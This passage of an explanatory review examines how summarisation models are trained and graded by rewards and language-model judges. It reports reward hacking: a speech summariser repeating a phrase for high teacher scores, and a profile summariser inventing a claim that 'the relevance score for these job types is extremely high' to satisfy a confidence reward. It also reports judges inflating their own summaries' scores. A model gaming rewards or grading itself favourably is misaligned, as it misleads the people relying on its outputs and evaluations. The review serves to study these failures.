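Scoring each sentence separately was not enough without tests for copying and empty sentences. The plain sentence reward, which had neither, led to more copying than in the starting model in all 20 cases. When the researchers removed only the copying test from ASC, Qwen3.5-9B copied 33% of its words. When they removed only the test for empty sentences, its error rate on one set of expert-written questions rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

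Human checks confirmed the improvement but suggest that it may be smaller than Gemma's verdicts indicate. For 250 questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, two annotators labelled one authored sentence from each model without knowing which model had written it. They found 33.2% of the starting model's sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% of the ASC model's ($p = 0.01$). This is a reduction of a quarter, while Gemma's verdicts on the same set of questions gave a reduction of 38%.

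### Whole answers no better than before

More supported sentences did not clearly make the answers better overall. Gemma and a second judge, from the French company Mistral, compared complete answers and were told to favour neither quotation nor length. Counting a tie as half a win, they preferred ASC's answers to the starting model's 51.0% and 49.1% of the time. The figures were about 43% for the KL penalty, and 35% and 31% for the copy penalty. ASC therefore avoided the other methods' loss of quality but brought no measurable gain.

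Human annotators were slightly more favourable to ASC, preferring its answer to the starting model's in 22 of 75 comparisons. They preferred the starting model's answer in 12 and rated the other 41 as ties. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The copying test compares only wording, so a close paraphrase passes it. One passage describes Linux as "very much like UNIX" and says it has become very popular "over the last several years". The starting model's sentence kept both phrases and counted as copied. The ASC model wrote "very similar to UNIX", kept the second phrase, and received credit for an authored sentence. The method doesn't usually seem to succeed this way, because sentences very close to the passages became rarer in 17 of the 20 cases. But a model trained for longer might rely more on small changes in wording.

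The experiments were also small. No model had more than 9 billion parameters, each question came with one to five short passages, and Pham and colleagues trained each competing method only once per model. A summary of a long report needs to combine distant parts of the source. Checkers often misjudge text that does this, and nobody has tested whether ASC helps with such summaries.

ASC also has a weakness, because it never gives credit for refusing to answer. Qwen3.5-9B's refusal rate fell from 4.9% to 0.2%. When the starting models refused, the passages usually did lack the answer, yet the ASC models answered most of those questions. On 181 such questions, Gemma rated the ASC answer above the refusal only 32% of the time.

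## Summaries judged and trained by other language models

A support checker measures only one quality of a summary. Developers who want a single grade for accuracy, coverage and readability often use a language-model judge instead. Researchers know much more about what these judges reward than about what summarisers learn from them.

### People and models rank the same summaries

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, had people and language models rate the same summaries. The sources were Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles about one event, recorded scientific talks and European Union laws in 24 languages. Each source had six summaries, one written by a person and the others by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and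 conciseness, then ranked all six without knowing who or what had written them.

Three crowd workers rated each of 1,820 sets of summaries. The same five models rated 11,499 sets. The main results exclude each model's ratings of its own summaries.

Depending on the model and dataset, people ranked the human-written summary above the model's 66% to 90% of the time, and model judges did so 70% to 95% of the time. Both gave the human summaries higher scores for informativeness and faithfulness. But people rated GPT and Claude 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human writers for coherence. The model judges rated Claude and Kimi slightly higher than the human writers for coherence, and Claude and Gemini higher for conciseness.

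These results conflict with earlier studies, including *References Matter*, in which people typically preferred models' summaries. Liu and colleagues suggest that when people give a single overall preference, fluent writing can hide missing content. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own raters also ranked the summaries overall and favoured the human ones.

The choice of sources and references probably contributed. Many earlier comparisons used the CNN/Daily Mail highlights, which often omit key points, whereas the European Union publishes official summaries of its laws. Long sources also widened the gap. The model judges scored the human summaries 0.18 points higher for informativeness on the shortest third of the scientific papers and 0.54 points higher on the longest third.

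The models might have seen the published human summaries during training. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers paid people to write 120 new summaries without AI tools. The human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset.

The crowd workers agreed well with one another, partly because the researchers selected them for agreement. Only 167 of 787 applicants passed a test of agreement with experts, and the researchers later excluded workers whose judgments drifted too far from the others'.

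The model judges' faithfulness scores may also measure something other than support from the source. For the scientific papers, four automatic checkers compared each claim with the paper alone and scored the models' summaries higher on average (0.741) than the human summaries (0.689). The model judges, however, rated the human summaries as more faithful, by 0.26 to 0.57 points depending on the paper's length.

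The human summaries in this dataset are news articles for general readers, and their writers often add background that is not in the paper. When the checkers could also search the web, the scores of the human summaries recovered. The judges may have rated true additions as faithful, much as GPT-4o-mini sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. Training on such scores could reward a summariser for adding claims that the judge would rate as true without the source.

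### Models that score their own summaries

*Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2024 which found that language models recognise their own writing and favour it. Liu and colleagues measured this effect by putting each model's ratings of its own summaries back into the averages. The table shows how many points higher the human summaries scored than each model's on the five-point scale. A negative number means the model's summaries scored higher.

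| Model | Faithfulness, own ratings left out | Faithfulness, own ratings included | Coherence, own ratings left out | Coherence, own ratings included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +0.34 | +0.23 | +0.02 | −0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.41 | +0.30 | +0.06 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 | +0.53 | +0.33 | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | +0.38 | +0.32 | −0.03 | −0.10 |

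Including the models' own ratings reduced the human writers' lead in every case, and also reduced it for informativeness and conciseness. In three cases, all on coherence or conciseness, the model moved ahead of the human writers.

The largest changes were on faithfulness, although those reversals make the bias look like a matter of style. A model's own rating is one of five in the average, so if including it changes the lead by some amount, the lead in the model's own ratings must differ from the average lead in the other four judges' ratings by five times that amount. For Claude's faithfulness, this is $5 \times (0.49 - 0.26) = 1.15$ points on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaged over the five models, the difference is about 0.71 points for faithfulness, 0.40 for coherence, 0.37 for conciseness and 0.32 for informativeness.

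A developer who asks a model to grade its own summaries is therefore likely to get an inflated picture of how faithful they are.

### Small judges and summaries unlike the human one

Fang and colleagues collected more than 94,000 judgments from nine smaller models, with roughly 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. For each judgment, a model received an article and two summaries, one by a person and one by a model, and chose the better summary. The articles came from CNN/Daily Mail and WikiSum, a collection of how-to articles. The researchers kept only articles whose human summaries had 95 to 105 words and asked the models to write about 100, so that length would have little effect on the judgments.

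Language-model judges often favour a summary because it comes first or last. The researchers therefore showed each pair in both orders and counted a preference only if the judge chose the same summary both times. Otherwise they recorded a tie.

They then compared the preferences with an overlap score, which averages two versions of ROUGE and two of BLEU, a similar word-counting measure from machine translation. Ordinary model summaries all scored below 0.55, so to get higher scores, the researchers also had models rephrase the human summaries while keeping their long phrases.

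The judges rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap. All nine except the smallest, the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, chose the machine summary more often as its wording differed more from the human one. Mistral 7B chose the machine summary less than a quarter of the time when the overlap score was above 0.5. The judges favoured machine summaries even when a 1-billion-parameter model had written them.

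Part of this pattern would appear without any bias against human writing. If two summaries are almost identical, a judge has little basis for choosing between them, and its answer can depend on the order in which they appear. Ties did become more common as overlap increased. Any consistent preference, right or wrong, is therefore easier to see when the summaries differ.

It is more informative that the judges almost never chose the human summary, but the study collected no human ratings to show which summary was better. Some of the machine summaries of news articles may have deserved to win, since the human-written highlights are often poor. The study also asked the judges to pick the best summary without giving them any criteria. Liu and colleagues used far larger judges, listed four criteria and chose different sources, and their judges favoured human writers. We can't tell which of these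 differences caused the opposite result.

### Harsh scores for fluent sentences

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* compared two judges, the 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, with human raters. The judges scored 1,600 summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles from SummEval, a widely used set of human ratings in which three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5. The table shows agreement with the experts' median score, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

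| Quality | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.35 |
| Fluency | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.39 |
| Relevance | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.06 |

Both judges agreed with the experts much more than the crowd workers did on three qualities. On fluency, both judges and the crowd workers had negative agreement with the experts, though the judges did not prefer the worse sentences.

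The measure compares observed disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Suppose the experts give four summaries 5, 5, 5 and 4, and a judge gives them 3, 3, 3 and 2. The judge puts them in the same order but is always two points lower. With squared differences as the measure of disagreement, $D_o$ is 4. The average squared difference between any two of the eight scores is about 2.71, so $\alpha$ is −0.47. (The paper uses a slightly different distance, designed for ordered ratings.)

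Much the same thing happened with fluency. The experts' median score was 5 for 86% of the summaries, while the judges usually gave lower scores. The judges' rankings still correlated weakly with the experts', at 0.25 for Gemma 3 and 0.30 for Qwen 3.5. The instructions may have contributed to the judges' lower scores, because they told the judges to mark down capitalisation errors, and all the summaries in the dataset are in lower case.

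For training, the order of the scores can matter more than their level. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, so the experts and the harsh judge in the example would produce the same advantages. A fixed bonus that a model gives to all its own summaries would also cancel out. The weak rank correlations are a more serious problem, because the judge would often push training towards the less fluent of two summaries.

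The judges' internal activations also contained information missing from their scores. The researchers trained simple statistical models on the expert ratings and tested them on 320 other summaries. There, the judges' fluency scores had an agreement of −0.42 for Gemma 3 and −0.11 for Qwen 3.5. A statistical model that used the probabilities the judge assigned to each possible score reached 0.38 and 0.39, and one that used selected activations reached 0.56 and 0.60. Correcting the scale therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the improvement.

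### When the grader and the test share flaws

Researchers can use a score to test a finished summariser or as a reward during training. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that evaluation metrics and reward models do almost the same job and share many flaws. Both can favour long answers, confident wording or style over content. Yet fewer than 10% of citations cross between the two research communities.

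One of Gehrmann's experiments tested whether language models could tell if a summary's content came from its article. It used 7,793 examples from SEAHORSE, a large collection of human judgments in several languages. A metric trained for the task had a correlation of 0.59 with the human judgments, compared with 0.50 for the best prompted language model. The metric was trained on data from the same collection, so it may have learned the annotators' habits as well as how to judge more accurately what the articles supported.

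Two of the strongest judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, while the human raters agreed on only 73%. If the two models agree this often but match people only moderately well, they probably make many of the same mistakes. That would make a second language model a weak held-out measure, because a summariser that learned to exploit a shared error would raise both scores.

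Gehrmann connects this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper recommends that the two communities share methods but keep their tools separate, so that the reward used in training isn't also used as the test.

None of the studies above trained a summariser on a judge's scores, so they can't show reward hacking. The next two cases provide some evidence of it, although neither used a judge's grades of whole summaries as its first reward.

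### A speech summariser that repeated itself

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Microsoft model to summarise recordings without first transcribing them. They first trained it to imitate summaries that GPT-4.1 had written for about a million recordings. They then used knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher". The student wrote its own summaries, and the teacher, GPT-4o working with text, graded every token.

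That grade was the probability $p_T(z \mid x, y)$, where $x$ is the source, $y$ is the summary so far and $z$ is a possible next token. Training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Ling and colleagues call $p_T$ the reward because it measures how good the token is in its context.

After this stage the student hallucinated more often. When asked to list the television shows named in a conversation, it wrote "How to Get Away" over and over. Ling and colleagues call this reward hacking, because repetitive or invented text still received high scores from the teacher.

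They didn't test why, but the form of the grade may explain it. The teacher's probabilities depend on what the student has already written. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model may give another repetition a high probability, even if it would never have started the list that way. The grade then rewards the student for repeating the phrase again, and no part of it assesses the finished summary.

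The last stage used DPO to correct this. The student wrote two summaries of each recording, GPT-4.1 chose the better one, and the researchers discarded pairs without a clear winner. A summary that keeps repeating one phrase should usually lose the comparison, because the judge sees the whole text. The table shows GPT-4.1's average scores, from 1 to 7, on three sets of recordings.

| Training so far | Microsoft's own meetings | AMI meetings | FLORAS |
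|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.97 | 5.14 | 5.14 |
| Imitation and distillation | 6.05 | 5.75 | 4.93 |
| Imitation, distillation and DPO | 6.36 | 6.26 | 5.74 |

Distillation raised the scores for both sets of meetings but lowered the score on FLORAS, which contains YouTube recordings in seven languages. The training recordings were all in English, so the drop may be due to language differences as well as hallucination.

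A weaker teacher gave worse results. When the researchers used the text version of Phi-4MM, the student's base model, as the teacher, the FLORAS score fell from 4.69 to 4.13 and the AMI score from 4.55 to 4.46. With GPT-4o as the teacher, both scores rose. The researchers think reward hacking is more common with smaller teachers.

Ling and colleagues say that DPO reduced hallucinations, but they don't report how many summaries contained repetitions or invented content before and after it, although a program could have counted the repetitions. GPT-4.1 wrote the first training summaries, chose the winners for DPO and graded the final results, so some of the improvement in the last row may come from learning what GPT-4.1 rates highly. The example and the researchers' observations make a good case that distillation produced the repetition, but the evidence that DPO fixed it depends heavily on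 GPT-4.1's grades.

### A profile summariser rewarded for helping a predictor

LinkedIn wanted short descriptions of its members that other models could use to recommend jobs. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write them from each member's profile, professional information, job applications and searches. These sources averaged about 5,000 tokens per member.

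A larger language model read the summary and a job posting, then predicted whether the member would apply. The summariser received a higher reward when the prediction matched what the member had done, so the reward did not come from a judgment of the summary's quality.

The researchers compared several versions of this reward. The simplest gave 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Another also took account of the predictor's confidence:

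$$R = (2y - 1)\big(\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})\big)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the member applied and 0 otherwise, so the first factor is +1 or −1. Suppose the member did apply. If the predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, the reward is about 0.41, and if it gives 0.95, the reward is about 2.94. Both predictions are correct and would earn 1 under the simple reward, but the confidence-based version pays seven times as much for the second. (The researchers limited the reward to between −4 and 6.)

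A summariser can increase this reward by emphasising whatever makes the predictor most certain. Arora and colleagues found that the summariser focused on members' recent activity and used little from the other sources. They explain that it favoured decisive information and ignored details that changed the prediction only slightly.

In an example with invented personal details, the member was a system administrator. The simple reward produced a summary that mentioned Windows, Linux and Azure skills and the jobs the person had applied for. The confidence-based summary repeated several times that the person applied for system administration and cloud jobs. Near the end, it included the sentence "The relevance score for these job types is extremely high", although no source had supplied such a score. The sentence resembles the assertions of faithfulness that Ramprasad and Wallace added to summaries,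 but the model wrote this one itself after training on a reward.

The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 judge the summaries, and people checked its judgments. A third reward in the comparison was based on how well the predictor ranked several jobs.

| Reward | Accuracy | Coverage of sources | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 89.5% | 80.7% | 94% |
| Confidence in the prediction | 84.7% | 80.1% | 75% |
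| Ranking of several jobs | 89.0% | 78.7% | 96% |

Accuracy and conciseness were clearly lower with the confidence-based reward. Coverage was almost the same, which fits poorly with the claim that the summariser neglected most of its sources, possibly because the measure counts how many sources the summary reflects at all. A brief mention of the profile could therefore count as much as a full description. The evidence that details disappeared comes mainly from the example and the researchers' own reading of the summaries.

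The comparison changed the reward but kept the task the same, so it is good evidence that the confidence-based reward caused the lower accuracy. It provides no evidence that a summariser had learned to exploit any of the stylistic preferences found in the studies of judges.

Summaries also gained reward in other ways. Without a limit on length, they grew rapidly, so the researchers subtracted $10^{-5}(L-150)^2$ from the reward of any summary whose length $L$ was above 150 tokens. The penalty is 0.1 points for a 250-token summary and 0.9 for a 450-token one. Some summaries also ended with a list of jobs the member might want, which the sources didn't always support. These lists always appeared in a new paragraph, so the researchers gave any summary with more than one paragraph a reward of −1.

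Arora and colleagues treated another kind of addition as a benefit. From a profile that contained only a job in education and a degree, the model wrote that the person's skills included public speaking and Microsoft Office. The researchers say such guesses fill gaps for members who have provided little information. The guesses may help a recommendation system, but they make the summary unfaithful by the definition used here. The example doesn't show whether training made them more common.

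The summaries served their intended purpose. In a two-week test with real users, they increased job applications by 1.2% compared with LinkedIn's earlier hand-designed features. Twenty LinkedIn employees rated summaries of themselves 4.05 out of 5 for factual accuracy, on average. The system is partly meant to leave out details that don't affect job recommendations, but this would become a problem if a recruiter read a summary as a fair account of the person.

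### A topic reward that did not produce repetition

Scores from language models don't always lead to obvious gaming. Li and colleagues, who combined ROUGE with rewards for topics and length in their work on summarising groups of documents, also trained a version without ROUGE. A 7-billion-parameter model listed the main topics of each source document and of the summary. A separate program measured the similarity $M_{ij}$ between document topic $i$ and summary topic $j$. With $n$ document topics and $m$ summary topics, the two parts of the reward were

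$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j M_{ij}, \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_i M_{ij}$$

Coverage is high when every document topic has a close match in the summary, and precision is high when every summary topic has a close match in the document. The topic reward is the harmonic mean of the two, averaged over the documents.

An obvious way for a model to game the grading would be to fill its summaries with topic words. Two of the researchers read 200 randomly chosen summaries from the trained models and found no pattern of excessive repetition. If none of the 200 was excessively repetitive, the true rate is probably below about 1.5%.

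The formula partly explains this. Suppose a summary of the Harwick story repeats "bridge repairs" ten times. Coverage counts only the best match for each document topic, so the repetitions add nothing, and the engineer's warning and the baker's objection still have no match. Li and colleagues point out that the length reward also discourages repetition.

Other measures also improved. On sets of news articles, training without ROUGE in the reward raised ROUGE-1 from 27.2 to 39.6, although better control of length could explain much of the gain. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's in 79 of 100 cases when they appeared first and in 69 of 100 when they appeared second. On related-work sections for scientific papers, the figures were only 57 and 54.

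The inspection looked for one kind of gaming, and a topic reward can miss others. "Engineer Tom Reed" and "engineer Dana Price" belong to almost the same topics, so swapping the names would hardly change the score. The researchers didn't report whether factual errors became more or less common.

### Training on several scores at once

Another way to prevent gaming is to grade several qualities together. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (2024) introduced FeedSum, which contains 125,000 pairs of documents and summaries, with feedback from language models on faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. The paper reports that training on this feedback improved summaries.

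Completeness depends on how many key facts a summary includes. Each key fact is a short sentence that states one important piece of information. The Harwick story has at least three: the council will close the bridge, the engineer warned about lorries, and the baker fears for the shops. The paraphrase includes all three, the copied sentence includes one, and the vague sentence includes none. A model can no longer get a high overall grade by writing one safe sentence, as it could with the support reward that Pham and colleagues tested.

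Grading more qualities creates a new problem, because some of them conflict. Liu, Ding and Henao (2026), in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, trained summarisers on scores for completeness and conciseness from FineSurE, a language-model evaluator. Adding a detail can make a summary more complete but less concise. Adding the two scores would give a summary with 0.9 for completeness and 0.1 for conciseness the same total as one with 0.5 for each.

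Their method therefore subtracts a penalty that depends on what the user asked for. For a balanced summary, the total becomes

$$S = S_{\text{com}} + S_{\text{con}} - \delta\,\lvert S_{\text{com}} - S_{\text{con}}\rvert$$

where $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\delta = 0.5$, the uneven summary gets 0.6 and the even one keeps its 1.0. For a user who wants more detail, the penalty instead favours completeness, and for one who wants a shorter summary it favours conciseness.

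The researchers left faithfulness out of this total because existing models already scored fairly well on it. Training would therefore not penalize a wrong name unless it also changed one of the other scores. The researchers report that their summaries stayed faithful.

Their three main measures of success, for ranking, overall quality and control, all use the same kind of scores that guided the training, so none is a held-out measure.

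## Summaries that keep the facts and change the tone or certainty

A summary can score well for accuracy, completeness and conciseness and still sound calmer or more certain than its source. Take this invented review:

> I am furious with Eastgate clinic, which lost my blood test twice. My headaches eased after I started its new tablets, but I was also sleeping more, so I doubt the tablets helped. The clinic has offered me a refund, but only if I withdraw my complaint.

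A model might write: "Eastgate clinic lost a patient's blood test twice. The patient's headaches eased after the patient started the clinic's new tablets, and the clinic has offered a refund."

The review supports all three statements, but the summary leaves out the anger, drops the condition on the refund, and will probably lead readers to credit the tablets with the improvement. It is therefore unfaithful, although a support checker that checks each statement separately would find no errors. The summary would also get full marks for coverage if the key facts were the lost test, the headaches and the refund. Its score would fall only if someone had also listed the anger, the doubt and the condition as key facts.

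"The tablets relieved the patient's headaches" would go further. The review doesn't support it, and a strict checker should reject it, but a rater might miss the error because the sentence adds no new name, number or event. Much of the evidence on scientific summaries concerns rewordings like this, which make a finding broader or more certain than it was in the source.

### Emotion lost in training

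Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, measured how training on human preferences affects emotion in summaries. They tested two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on Reddit posts and CNN/Daily Mail articles with a clearly positive or negative tone. Including translations, the texts were in English, Arabic, Finnish, French, German, Hungarian, Italian and Spanish. Some versions of the models were trained with PPO and a reward model, and others with DPO.

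A separate classifier gave each summary a sentiment score, and the researchers calculated the variance of the scores across the dataset. If four summaries score −0.8, −0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, the variance is 0.4. If training halves every score, the variance falls to 0.1. In the table, $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point. DPO has no separate penalty, but its $\beta$ has a similar effect.

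| Training | $\beta$ | Sentiment variance | Change | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only (starting model) | n/a | 0.210 | n/a | 35.8 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% | 36.2 |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% | 36.8 |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% | 37.1 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% | 36.1 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% | 36.4 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% | 36.7 |

Krasitskii and colleagues put the overall loss of variance at 30–40% for PPO and 25–30% for DPO, though individual settings vary more widely. ROUGE-L rose slightly as variance fell, so a developer who tracked only ROUGE would have seen an improvement.

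The variance would fall if the summaries became neutral or if they all became equally angry, but two other results make neutrality more likely. A measure of the difference in sentiment between the summaries and their sources rose from 0.082 to 0.145. Three people also compared 50 pairs of summaries, and their average rating for emotional expression fell from 3.4 for the starting model to 2.1 after PPO. The sample is small, but the ratings are consistent with the classifier's results. In the researchers' examples, the summaries kept the facts and replaced the charged wording, though the researchers did not count factual errors.

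### Dividing the blame among parts of the training

The researchers then asked which part of the training was responsible. PPO's loss has a term for the reward, a term for the KL penalty and a "clipping" term that limits each update. Their method, which they call policy attribution, works as follows:

1. Take the model's parameters before training on feedback, $\theta'$, and after it, $\theta$.
2. Select the tenth of tokens that carry the most sentiment.
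3. Move from $\theta'$ to $\theta$ in 50 equal steps. At each step, calculate how each term of the loss responds to a change in the log probability of a selected token.
4. Average the results and multiply by the change in parameters.
5. Add up the scores for all the selected tokens, counting a negative score as suppression by that term.

The score of token $t$ for one term of the loss is

$$S(t) = \frac{\theta-\theta'}{50}\,\sum_{k=1}^{50} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_t}\right|_{\text{step } k}$$

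where $L$ is that term and $\ell_t$ is the log probability of the token, given the source and the summary so far.

This formula can't be the whole procedure, because taken literally it would give "furious" and "the" the same KL score. The paper defines the KL term as the log probability of the summary under the policy minus its log probability under the starting model. A summary's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so the derivative with respect to any one of them is 1.

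In the main result, the KL penalty, which restrains training, accounts for about 82% of the suppression of emotional words. If this is right, the flat tone comes mostly from the penalty rather than the grader's preferences, and developers should loosen the penalty before they replace the grader.

But the paper's figures don't support that reading of the 82%. The paper splits each term's scores separately into positive and negative parts, which are 18% and 82% for the KL penalty, 42% and 58% for the reward, and 25% and 75% for clipping. The 82% is a share of the penalty's own scores, so it doesn't show how much of the total suppression came from the penalty. If the reward's scores added up to 100 units in size and the other two terms' to 10 each, the negative parts would be 58 units for the reward, 8.2 for the KL penalty and 7.5 for clipping, and the penalty would account for only 11% of the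 suppression.

### Whether the KL penalty flattens summaries

The experiments varied the penalty, so the case against it doesn't depend on attribution alone. Emotion fell each time the penalty rose, which is evidence that the penalty matters, but the direction of the effect is puzzling.

The penalty is zero at the start of training and grows only as the policy moves away from the starting model, so something else has to move the policy first. The penalty then pulls the policy back towards the starting model, which had the highest variance, so a stronger penalty should preserve more emotion.

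If the reward model prefers neutral summaries, they should become less common as $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty, increases. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write an angry summary or a neutral one, and the reward model scores the neutral one 0.1 higher. Pham and colleagues used a formula for the KL penalty, derived in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), that weights each summary by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is its reward. The neutral summary's share would then be 88% with $\beta$ at 0.05, 73% at 0.10 and 62% at 0.20. Krasitskii and colleagues found the reverse, with the most neutral summaries at 0.20.

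In experiments, a KL penalty often, though not always, preserves the variety of a model's outputs, a related property. In *SuperHF* (2023), a model trained without the penalty collapsed into writing nearly identical text, while one trained with a strong penalty stayed about as varied as the starting model. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports a diversity score of 0.931 under a strong penalty on one planning task, close to the initial model's 0.91.

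The sentiment results could still be right. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* explains that the reward, the starting model and the strength of the penalty together determine what policy training produces, so variance need not change steadily with $\beta$. For example, a weak penalty might let the policy find unusual, emotional summaries that the reward model scores highly, while a moderate penalty might keep it to ordinary, neutral ones. But a strong enough penalty should still bring the variance back towards 0.210, unless it made training unstable.

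Krasitskii and colleagues ran PPO only with the penalty set to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. A run with no penalty would be the most useful addition. If its summaries kept nearly all the emotion, the penalty would be the likely cause of the loss. If they were still flat, the reward alone would be enough to explain it. The DPO results can't separate these two explanations, because DPO also learns from preferences while restraining the model.

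The researchers also suggest that the grader may be the cause. People disagree about emotional wording, so a reward model that learns from many raters may treat neutral wording as the safer choice. The researchers didn't test this by changing the raters or the reward model.

To remedy this, they weakened the penalty for emotional words only. When they halved it, variance recovered from 0.121 to 0.167, and ROUGE-L was 36.3. But the ordinary run at 0.05, which halves the penalty for every word, had a variance of 0.184 and a ROUGE-L of 36.2. By these measures, singling out emotional words brought no clear benefit.

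### A June paper with a different figure

*Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, June 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, used the same two models, the same datasets and the same three penalty strengths. Variance again fell as the penalty rose, from 0.58 to 0.44. The scale differs from that of the August paper's main results, so only the direction is comparable.

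This time the researchers attributed 62% of the suppression to the KL penalty, 28% to the reward and 10% to clipping. These shares add up to 100%, so they do show how the suppression was divided among the three terms. However, the June and August results differ on the reward. In June, its average score was positive for emotional words (0.42 for positive words and 0.40 for negative ones), so it favoured them on balance. In August, 58% of its attribution was negative.

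The two papers' figures on languages also conflict. Both papers state that summaries lose more emotion in languages with complex word forms, such as Finnish and Hungarian. The June figures fit this claim, with variance falling by 25% between source and summary in English and by 38% in Hungarian. In the August paper, Hungarian summaries had a higher variance after training than English ones (0.175 against 0.121), but the paper gives no starting figures by language to explain why. In the June paper, the researchers warn that machine translation may have altered the sentiment and that their attribution scores are approximate.

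Together, the papers give reasonable evidence that training on preferences made these models' summaries more neutral. They don't establish that the KL penalty was the main cause.

### Scientific findings stated too broadly

Certainty is easier to check in science, where authors often state exactly whom they studied and for how long. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the originals. The sources were 200 abstracts from medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles. The researchers looked for three changes:

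- A claim about particular people or a stated quantity becomes a general claim about a whole category.
- A result in the past tense moves into the present. For example, caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats in one abstract, but "does not significantly increase" them in the summary.
- A description becomes a recommendation. One abstract's authors said that their results supported using the Mediterranean diet, and the model wrote that doctors and patients "should" consider it.

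In one abstract, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, many of whom took other treatments. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. The table shows how many more of each model's 100 summaries did.

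| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. Across the models tested, the odds of a broad conclusion were 1.90 times as high with that request as with a simple one (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee speculate, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracy may cause it, much as telling people not to think of something makes it harder for them to avoid. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0, which makes a model's word choices least random, than at 0.7.

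For the full articles, the researchers compared summaries from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with expert-written summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70), while the experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models' figure at about 68%, which is a little over twice as common rather than nearly five times. Press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate, might have done worse than the experts.

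Some of these changes are less serious than others. Replacing "was associated" with "is associated" counts as a broader claim, although many readers wouldn't notice the difference. When given a simple request, the four older models added a new recommendation in only 1.5% to 3% of summaries. The broad claims also often kept hedges such as "may" and "suggests".

An abstract may itself overstate an article's findings. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of each article. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to make stronger claims than discussion sections. A summary can therefore match the abstract and still make stronger claims than the full article.

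### Confident wording and the people who grade it

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training on human feedback may have contributed, because raters may prefer confident answers that seem to apply widely. But they compared finished models, which differ in their data, size and every stage of training. They point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then a preview release, generalised less than most of the other new models, but its preview status doesn't show how much feedback training it had received. Comparing one model before and after that training, like the comparison for sentiment, would give much better evidence.

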